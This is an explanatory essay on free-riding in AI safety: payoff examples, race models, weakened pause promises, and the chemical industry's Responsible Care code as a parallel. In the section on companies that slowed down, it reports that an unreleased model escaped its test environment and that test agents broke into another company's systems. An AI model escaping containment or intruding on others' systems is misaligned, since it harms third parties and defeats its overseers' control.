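Ordinary users have been less encouraging. InfoQ describes mostly hostile replies to Anthropic's and OpenAI's November announcements, including one from a user who thought heavy safety measures made the models less safe. People who reply to executives online are a poor sample of customers, and some of them doubted the companies' motives more than the safeguards.

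Buyers are likely to value misuse protections less than other safeguards. A customer benefits directly when an AI system is accurate or keeps data private. A filter against biological weapons mainly protects strangers, and it sometimes blocks the customer's harmless questions by mistake. Biologists run into these mistakes most often, so a looser filter is easiest to sell to them.

### Where reputation stops working

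A safeguard helps a company's reputation only if people can see it working. Few outsiders can judge how well a developer guards its weights, and when a filter works, nothing visible happens. Anthropic has said that it blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, but the public has to take its word for that. A company that quietly loosens such a filter to save money may face no consequences for a long time. Barnett and King's data show a similar problem with investors. Accidents in which nobody was hurt were too minor to move even the responsible company's share price, though these near misses can be a warning of worse to come.

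For a safeguard to benefit a company, people must also be able to trace harm to the company responsible. A chemical plant's owner is easy to identify, but Barnett and King still excluded transport spills because it was unclear whether people would blame the haulier, the producer or the seller. Misuse of AI is often harder to trace. Someone who receives a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a model did. The fraudster may have used several models, or an open-weight model with its refusals trained away, running on a private computer where its developer has no record of its use. If nobody can identify the model, the careless developer keeps its customers and the whole industry shares the blame.

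## When does free-riding stop competitors from following?

Developers can all want the public to trust their industry and still each decide not to spend money on earning that trust. Whether free-riding is profitable depends on a few quantities, which made-up numbers can illustrate.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

A company that cares only about its own results adopts a safeguard when its private gain plus its share of the common gain exceeds what it gives up. The private gain, such as new customers, goes only to the adopter, while all developers share the common gain, such as public trust. What the company gives up includes users who leave for a rival with fewer restrictions.

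Suppose five developers of equal size are each deciding whether to install a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Installing one costs a developer 6. Each filter produces a common gain of 10, split equally, so every developer gets 2 from it, whoever installs it. The developer that installs it also gets a private gain of 1.

A developer that adopts alone gets 2 + 1 − 6 = −3. If all five adopt, each gets 10 + 1 − 6 = 5. But a developer that stays out while the other four adopt gets 8, with nothing subtracted.

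| Other developers that adopt | Result if this one adopts | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

In every row, a developer gets 3 more by staying out. They therefore all stay out and get 0, although they could all have had 5.

The result can change with the private gain, the penalty for staying out or the companies' market shares. If the private gain is above 4, adopting is profitable even for a company that does it alone, and all five install the filter without any agreement. A penalty above 3 for staying out has the same effect, whether it is a fine, a lost contract or expulsion from a trade association. Suppose instead that one developer holds 60% of the market, the other four hold 10% each, and each gets a matching share of the common gain. The large one gets 6 + 1 − 6 = 1 by adopting alone, so it adopts. Each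 small one would get 1 + 1 − 6 = −4 from adding its own filter, so it stays out and gains 1 from the large company's filter, the same as the large company's net gain.

### What the example assumes

The five companies decide once, at the same time, and cannot make binding agreements. Each filter adds the same common gain regardless of how many others exist. The common gain counts only benefits to developers, not the much larger benefits to people spared an attack, so even a safeguard that is clearly worth having for society can fail the test.

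The large company adopts the filter only because it costs the same as a small company's. Writing a policy costs about the same for a company of any size, but other safeguards cost more as use grows. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, puts the computing power needed to monitor its models at about 20% of what the monitored models use. If the filter's cost rose in proportion to size, the company with 60% of the market would face a cost of 18 and, like the others, would not adopt it.

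The example also leaves out where lost users go. Suppose 4 of the cost of 6 comes from users leaving, with 1 going to each of four rivals that have no filter. A developer that holds out against four adopters then gains users from all of them and gets 12 instead of 8. If all five adopt, no rival without a filter is left for users to switch to, and each developer gets 9 instead of 5. Holding out still yields 3 more, so each developer has the same incentive not to adopt, but all of them have more to gain from a rule that binds everyone.

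Real competitors also meet repeatedly, which discourages free-riding. If the other four would drop their filters as soon as one company did, the first company to quit would gain 3 once and then lose 5 in every later round. But this deterrent works only if the others notice, and it is hard to see from outside that a company has loosened a filter.

### Small groups and dominant members

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic version of this argument: a large group will usually fail to provide something that benefits all its members unless each member faces a separate reward or penalty. The private gain and the penalty in the example are incentives of this kind. Small groups do better because each member receives a larger share of whatever it contributes to and can see who is not contributing. A group may also succeed because one member's share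 is so large that it will provide the benefit alone. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, and it happens to the company with 60% of the market.

The small number of leading AI developers is a reason for some hope. In the example, three of the five companies would be enough to make a filter worthwhile for those who install it. Each of the three would get 1 rather than nothing, while the two outsiders would get 6 each. The three could keep cooperating if each believed that the other two would drop the filter if it did. This pattern, in which a few leaders share a safeguard that the rest ignore, closely resembles the gap in the AI Safety Index between the top three companies and everyone else, although those three also have more money and staff.

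No AI developer seems likely to act as the dominant member. Several companies are close together at the top, and in the example a company would adopt alone only if it received more than half of the common gain.

### Models of AI races

The main drawback of some safeguards is that they slow a company down. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much to slow down for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The danger rises as more teams join and as they become more hostile to each other's success. It also rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, probably because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners would put it ahead.

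*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, models the period between AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them.

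| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The first three rows fit Olson's point about small groups. The common rule is the pace that would be best for the three companies jointly, which is far slower than any of them would choose.

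Free-riding is only part of the reason competitors don't follow. In Gan's model, three companies acting together would accept another month of delay if it reduced the danger by at least 0.25%. A company racing the others would require 8.3%. About half a percentage point of the difference is due to free-riding, since each company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the lead.

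That split understates the importance of free-riding, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger also gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. Removing the competition for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after free-riding closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, so free-riding then explains slightly more than half of the gap.

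Gan also works out what happens if one company slows to the common pace by itself. The other two slow down a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three were bound to that pace.

These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of competition to match. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes them spend half.

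The model is also about speed, not safety features. The companies are identical, and each spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety. When Gan raises that to 25% for everyone, the companies race faster in response, and the risk falls only to 54%. The model therefore cannot show whether competitors would copy a filter or a watermark. It is more useful for thinking about promises to pause, which concern speed.

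The two models seem to give conflicting results about openness. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which companies find it harder to hold back when they cannot see each other's capabilities, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found more information dangerous. The difference may be that the teams in the second model choose once, while companies that can watch each other over time can also respond to a rival that speeds up.

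### What happened to the promises to pause

A promise to pause is one of the most burdensome safeguards a developer can offer, because every week of delay may let a rival move ahead. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had made them depend on what competitors do. The reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it, and the four companies take different approaches to such clauses.

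Anthropic changed the most. In February 2026, it dropped its old promise in version 3.0 of its safety framework, and it has revised the text several times since. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

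Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, as economists call the trap in the five-developer example. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

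Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Both concern models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
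- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

Neither promise covers the case in which one rival is close behind and careless. A pause would do the most harm in that case, which is probably also the most likely one.

Anthropic promises some protections regardless of what its rivals do. It says it will maintain or improve its filters, access controls and other measures against people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help a well-funded team create new weapons, it promises to extend protections of the same strength to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry would also require security that could stop such a team from stealing the model. The unconditional promises therefore cover measures Anthropic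 already has in place, while the conditional ones cover measures that would slow it down or cost much more.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches its "High" danger threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

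Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it said it was rewriting most of the document. It was still working on a framework for its newer practices in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, so the clause may be changed or removed.

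In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all the relevant developers applied them. Whether DeepMind adopted them might depend on whether others did.

Meta does not need a separate clause because its "uniquely enable" thresholds already include a comparison with rivals. Meta presumably reasons that a second dangerous model adds little danger if people can already use the first.

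### Free-riding in writing, or a sensible refusal?

A critic can read these clauses as written permission to free-ride, since each company reserves the right to stop paying for safety when it becomes expensive. The companies defend the clauses by arguing that a safeguard no competitor has adopted may cost a great deal and protect no one.

The defence is sound if a safeguard works only when everyone has it. For example, if someone who wants to make a weapon needs only one unguarded model, four filters out of five achieve nothing. (How often misusers actually switch provider is a separate question.) In the example, a developer that adopted alone would then get 1 − 6 = −5, worse than before. But if the fifth filter produces the whole common gain of 50, the last developer to join gets 10 + 1 − 6 = 5, compared with 0 for staying out, so it no longer has any reason to free-ride. It needs only to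 be confident that the others will join. Promising to adopt if the others do doesn't reduce safety and may help them all to agree.

When rivals are careful, a free-rider stays out and enjoys the benefit, while a company that refuses only useless sacrifices joins in. By this test Anthropic's clauses look better than the critics allow, because they oblige it to match careful rivals as well as letting it relax when rivals are careless. But the conditions are very hard to meet. Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor with such a model, it judges that evidence itself, and it expects that in many cases it will not have enough information. One secretive competitor could keep the promise from ever taking effect.

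OpenAI's clause has the opposite strengths. If OpenAI applies the condition about overall risk honestly, it can weaken a safeguard only where the stronger version was no longer doing much good. However, the clause lets OpenAI loosen safeguards but doesn't commit it to tighten them when a rival does better. OpenAI also judges whether it has met its own conditions. Its leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

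The claim that a pause by one company would not improve safety is probably too strong. In Gan's model, such a pause improves safety by about a quarter as much as a rule that applied to every company. Anthropic actually argues that a pause could do harm by giving the lead to less careful developers. Gan's model can't be used to test this because all the companies in it are equally careful. The argument may be right for the most careful developer, but every developer can make it about itself, even though it can't be true of all of them.

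Conditional promises can also fail even when companies make them in good faith. If each company waits for evidence that the others have acted, none has to go first, and five companies that would all gladly install a filter together may never do so. An unconditional promise by one company could break that deadlock, which is why the change at Anthropic matters even if the old promise was never secure.

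People disagree about whether the old promise was unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that the company could have made the promise conditional from the start if that was what it meant, and called the change "massive". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic had largely given up on hard commitments, though he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. Whether or not the promise was conditional, a rival would have had good reason to doubt that it could rely on Anthropic's restraint, since the company could always rewrite the policy.

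### Weakening that has little to do with rivals

A company can weaken its safeguards without calculating that it can rely on a rival's. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations under pressure to deliver come to accept risks that they once thought unacceptable. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen seal damage on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more tolerable, until the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The paper argues by analogy with Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, so it shows that such drift is possible in AI companies but not how common it is.

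Some of Anthropic's smaller changes could be drift of this kind. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months, which Anthropic justified by saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it turned on its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its filters than by stealing it. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic did not cite competitors in either case. A rule binding all developers would remove the excuse that a rival is ahead, but it would not by itself stop a company from convincing itself that its own standards are too strict.

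### Companies that slowed down anyway

Developers have sometimes slowed down without waiting for competitors to do the same. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. The company also delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

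The adoption rule can explain this. OpenAI's test agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so the harm was easy to trace and OpenAI stood to suffer if it happened again. Much of the benefit of stopping therefore went to OpenAI itself.

Not all of OpenAI's rivals followed its slowdown. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be hard to reach.

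Anthropic delayed its next model in November mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay is harder to explain by private gain alone, which counts against the most cynical reading of Anthropic's clauses. In April, the company had told readers of its policy that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it used that freedom when it delayed the model.

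Both companies nevertheless want a rule for everyone. Amodei has called for a waiting period set by law, and OpenAI has proposed that developers show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and says its own pause showed this. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

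## What did the chemical industry's code achieve without penalties?

A trade association can partly bind competitors to a common rule without legislation by making a code a condition of membership. The American chemical industry did this in 1989 with Responsible Care, adopted after the Bhopal disaster. American law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions and worst accidents, so researchers could compare members' plants with those of other companies. For roughly the first fifteen years, members faced no compulsory outside inspection and, in practice, no penalty for failing to meet the code.

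### How the code worked

The chemical industry's code began in Canada. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes how the Canadian producers' association wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979. Several members were reluctant to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat it as the standard of care after an accident. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow in particular, but people farther away judged it by the whole industry, so Dow gained little from running its own plants well. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the association made signing a condition of membership.

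American companies had the same problem. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care for all its members, roughly 180 companies that made most of the country's chemicals. Members accepted ten principles, such as reporting hazards promptly to the public and helping to deal with old waste. They also had to follow six sets of rules containing more than 100 management practices. These covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, fire and leak prevention, employees' health, transport, and how suppliers and customers handle chemicals.

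The rules required certain practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste and emissions, for example, but each chose its own target. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. The Seoul commitments similarly let AI developers set their own thresholds.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote. One reason was that competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on each other. The association instead offered help to slow members, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

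Outsiders found it hard to learn what members were doing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered every question.

### Who joined

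King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996. Members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers measured pollution with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of emissions from individual plants. They gave more weight to chemicals that companies must report to the authorities after smaller spills. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, so a large plant did not look dirty just because of its size.

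Larger companies, companies that mainly made chemicals, and companies with well-known names joined more often. This was expected, because these companies had the most to lose if the industry's reputation was bad. The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names and brands they recognised.

Companies in dirtier branches also joined more often, as did companies whose plants were dirtier than expected for their size and branch. This looks like adverse selection, but dirty companies may also have joined because they needed advice, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The problem didn't grow after 1990. Companies that joined or left after that year were much like the existing members, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid the association's reputation.

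### Did members pollute less?

The chemical industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1990 and 1996. An association could easily present that drop as its own success, so King and Lenox asked whether members improved faster than other companies over those years.

A negative number in the table means that members improved more slowly. The unit is one standard deviation, which measures how much emissions vary among similar plants.

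| Comparison | Difference in yearly improvement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies with other companies | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Members' plants with other plants | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Each company with its own record | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Each plant with its own record | −0.009 | 0.021 |

Researchers usually treat a difference as real if it is at least about twice its standard error. By that test, members improved more slowly than other companies in the first two rows. Those results could be misleading if members differed from the others in some lasting way that nobody measured, such as making a product that is hard to produce cleanly.

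The last two rows deal with this problem by using fixed effects, which compare each company or plant only with itself in other years, so its permanent traits can't affect the result. The drawback is that the estimate of membership's effect then depends only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, because the others' membership never changed. Those companies' rate of improvement did not change by more than chance could explain. King and Lenox therefore have good evidence that members did not improve faster, and weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

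King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. From 1990, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. The gap remained when they compared each company with its own record, although they had only three years of data from before the code. They suggest the code may have helped most outside the association, by drawing campaigners' attention to non-members.

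King and Lenox's main comparisons explain less than 7% of the variation in how fast companies improved. They put this down partly to emissions falling in sudden drops when a company installs new equipment.

### Correcting for the choice to join

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. The code looks less effective than it is if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, and more effective than it is if they join to get credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

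In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect of the code itself by comparing plants whose companies joined for reasons unrelated to those plants with similar plants outside the code. They found such reasons in the companies' other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the code, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The researchers also used other predictors of joining, such as whether a company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

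This early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Without correcting for which companies chose to join, it found that members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants. The correction reduced the difference to between 3% and 5%, which could be due to chance. Much of the original gap therefore existed because companies that found it hard to cut pollution chose to join. Even on the estimate most favourable to the code, it reduced pollution by no more than about 2%.

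The two economists published a final version in 2013, covering 3,278 plants, with worse results than the earlier one. Joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. Joining also raised pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, by 15.1%.

The difference between the two versions is a reason not to rely heavily on the 15.9% figure. The method also assumes that Dow's staff in Louisiana learn nothing from its plant in New Jersey, which is doubtful, although the researchers' statistical checks showed no sign of a problem. But neither version showed that members polluted less, which agrees with King and Lenox.

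A promise to pollute less could lead a company to pollute more, possibly because membership eases pressure from regulators. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's recent conduct does not trigger planned inspections, so members probably benefited from their reputation. Pollution inspectors may have treated members the same way, but the study did not cover them.

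Besides helping a company in court, membership can make a poor performer harder to spot. King and Lenox call this a smokescreen. Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The code's record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Before any correction, members had more accidents than other companies (1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12), but their plants were larger and often used more dangerous processes.

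The researchers again needed a reason for joining that was unrelated to accidents, and this time they used a federal rule on hazardous air pollutants. Companies that emitted a lot of these had to install controls whether they joined or not, so joining cost them less, and the controls should have little effect on explosions or falls. With this correction, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. They estimate that even this smaller effect saved $180 million a year.

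The evidence for the larger figure is weak. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same work, shows that the figure passes only a looser statistical test than researchers usually require, and that the effect on fatal accidents could be due to chance. The estimates also contradict each other. They imply that without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code, even though the second group is part of the first. The code probably prevented some accidents, but the true number may be much closer to the lower estimate.

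The gain may also have faded. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and other companies. Either the code helped mainly in its early years, or the rest of the industry caught up.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why the same code might reduce accidents but not pollution. A company that has fewer accidents faces fewer lawsuits and lower insurance costs, and it can achieve much of this by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Workers also want a safe plant. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal, so companies saved little by reducing them. As in the five-developer example, accident prevention had a large private gain and a low cost. The code seems to have reminded companies to do something that was already in their interest.

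### The defenders' case

Supporters of the code argue that companies can influence each other without formal penalties. At quarterly regional meetings, the chief executives of leading companies pressed those whose companies were behind. King and Lenox accept that this could work in principle, since a poor record is embarrassing even in a closed meeting. They describe two other ways a code might change behaviour. Companies may come to believe in its aims, for instance by accepting that they owe something to the people who live near their plants. They may also learn cheaper or better methods from each other, and the association held many workshops for this purpose.

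There is some evidence that the code spread good practice, but mainly among companies that were already ahead. In a 1995 study of 16 plants, cited by King and Lenox, Nash and Howard found that the code had most influence on companies that already had an environmental programme. Information flowed more easily among the advanced companies than from them to the laggards.

Defenders can fairly add that the code covers more than emissions. A study of emissions would miss a company's emergency planning with the local fire service or its training for the drivers who carry its chemicals. The industry wrote the code after Bhopal, so managers may have put the safety rules first. If members taught safer methods to suppliers and customers who had not joined, a comparison with non-members would understate the benefit.

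The strongest figures in the code's favour come from Canada. Moffet and colleagues report that members of the Canadian association cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. They concede that reporting laws, legal limits and government programmes caused part of the fall. But members and outsiders, including officials and environmental campaigners, agreed that Responsible Care had helped ensure that all members made cuts, not just a few leaders. If that is right, the code made competitors more alike by improving the weaker ones.

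The evidence on the Canadian code has no comparison group. The American industry's emissions also fell steeply, and members of its code did no better than other companies. The Canadian code was stricter than the American one. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed its rules through six or seven drafts. Members reported their emissions publicly, and from 1994 outsiders checked whether they were following the rules. The association asked one company to leave for neglecting its duties to consult the public. If the Canadian code worked, that may be because it had some of the enforcement that the American code lacked.

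### What certification changed

The American association added checks slowly. In 1996 it introduced reviews in which people from other chemical companies looked at a member's management but did not look for breaches of the law. When the Public Interest Research Group repeated its telephone test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information the code required.

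King and Lenox's findings added to the pressure. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry resisted at first, then replaced the programme's leadership, arranged for outsiders to verify compliance, and designed a way to discipline and help companies that fell short. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, the law had also come to require much of what the code did, and companies had begun to distance themselves from the code. That year the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. Audits began in 2005, every member had to complete one by the end of 2007, and companies must renew their certificates every three years.

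Two studies tested the effect of third-party certification by comparing the change in members' results after 2005 with the change in other companies' results over the same period, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covered 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions.

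The accident result is imprecise because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study included only 150 in sixteen years, 55 of them at members' plants. It estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents a year per 100 plants, with a margin of error of about 0.5 in either direction. Members had about 0.8 accidents per 100 plants, so certification could have halved that rate without the researchers being able to detect it.

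Early results on emissions were more hopeful. In 2014, Li and colleagues cited preliminary work showing that emissions fell after certification, but the finding did not hold up in the study published in 2019. King also saw signs of improvement, including research showing that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in 2005, the year the audits began, so the audits cannot have caused the improvement.

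Certification probably changed little because auditors checked whether a company had the management practices that the code required. The code had never set a level of emissions, so a company could pass its audit without cutting them. Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had an interest in preventing accidents, which left the auditors little to add.

Certification also did not make it easy for outsiders to see which companies belonged. Li and colleagues had to guess some companies' status between 2002 and 2004 because the association refused repeated requests for its membership records. They noted in 2014 that it had never expelled a member for failing to comply. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports that 21 state legislators had asked it to expel three makers of flame retardants for unethical behaviour.

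The American Chemistry Council now says about 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits. In February 2026 the Canadian association agreed to make the American certification the only one its members can use, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026).

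## Does outside checking make companies keep their promises?

In outside verification, someone the company does not control checks whether it has done what it promised. The chemical industry made such checks compulsory in 2005, and researchers found no effect on pollution or accidents. Checks elsewhere have sometimes worked better, and the results seem to depend on what the inspectors look at, who pays them and what a company loses by failing.

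### What a check has to achieve

Lenox describes three weaknesses of a code that nobody checks. Poor performers can join to look better than they are, members can break their promises, and outsiders cannot tell good performers from poor ones.

Suppose ten developers sell AI models, five of them careful and five careless, and all ten sign a code. A customer who picks a signatory at random has a 50% chance of getting a careful one, the same as before the code existed. Now suppose an inspector examines all ten, certifies every careful developer and catches four of the five careless ones. Five of the six certified developers are careful, so a customer who picks one of them at random has an 83% chance of getting a careful one.

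An unchecked code can also become the smokescreen that King and Lenox describe, because careful developers have less reason to publish test results once all ten can say they signed it. According to Lenox, companies have another reason to stay silent, because campaigners sometimes go after the company that discloses the most, since it is the one they can examine.

Checking also changes what a member gains by cheating. In the earlier five-developer example, a filter costs 6 and brings its owner 2 from the common gain and 1 from new customers. A developer that announces a filter but never installs it keeps the customers, so it ends up 4 better off than an honest one. If an inspector would catch it half the time, the penalty must be above 8 to make cheating worse than installing the filter. If the chance is one in four, the penalty must be above 16. Weaker inspection therefore requires heavier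 penalties, but a member facing a heavy penalty can leave the association.

### Four trade associations with different rules

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four American trade codes in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003). They found that more polluting companies tended to join codes that carried no real threat of expulsion, but they did not find this pattern in codes where members risked being thrown out.

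| Code | Outside checks | What a member risked |
|---|---|---|
| Textile makers | None | Nothing |
| Chemical makers (Responsible Care) | Optional | Pressure from other members |
| Forest and paper companies | Optional | Expulsion |
| Chemical distributors | Compulsory | Expulsion |

Four codes are too few to show that the threat of expulsion made the difference, since the industries also differ in size, customers and public image. But the distributors' history shows how their association came to accept strict rules. Chemical makers had promised under Responsible Care to watch over the companies that handled their products, and their contracts let them audit a distributor at any time. A distributor with many suppliers therefore faced many different audits, and the distributors' association decided that one common audit would be less trouble.

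In 1994 the association began requiring members to send their environmental policies to an outside company for review, and it expelled three that refused. In 1998 it voted for visits to members' sites, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them. All twelve were removed before any inspector had found fault with them. A good screen should work roughly this way, because companies that expect to fail have the most reason to refuse.

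By April 2000 the inspectors had made more than 120 visits and found only three companies that needed a second one. The weak companies may have already left, but the test was also fairly easy. For example, inspectors checked that a distributor had a procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals, but not how well it worked. Eighteen chemical makers wanted to know more, so they paid for a separate inspection that described how workers unloaded the trucks. Nash knew of no study of whether the distributors' code reduced spills or accidents.

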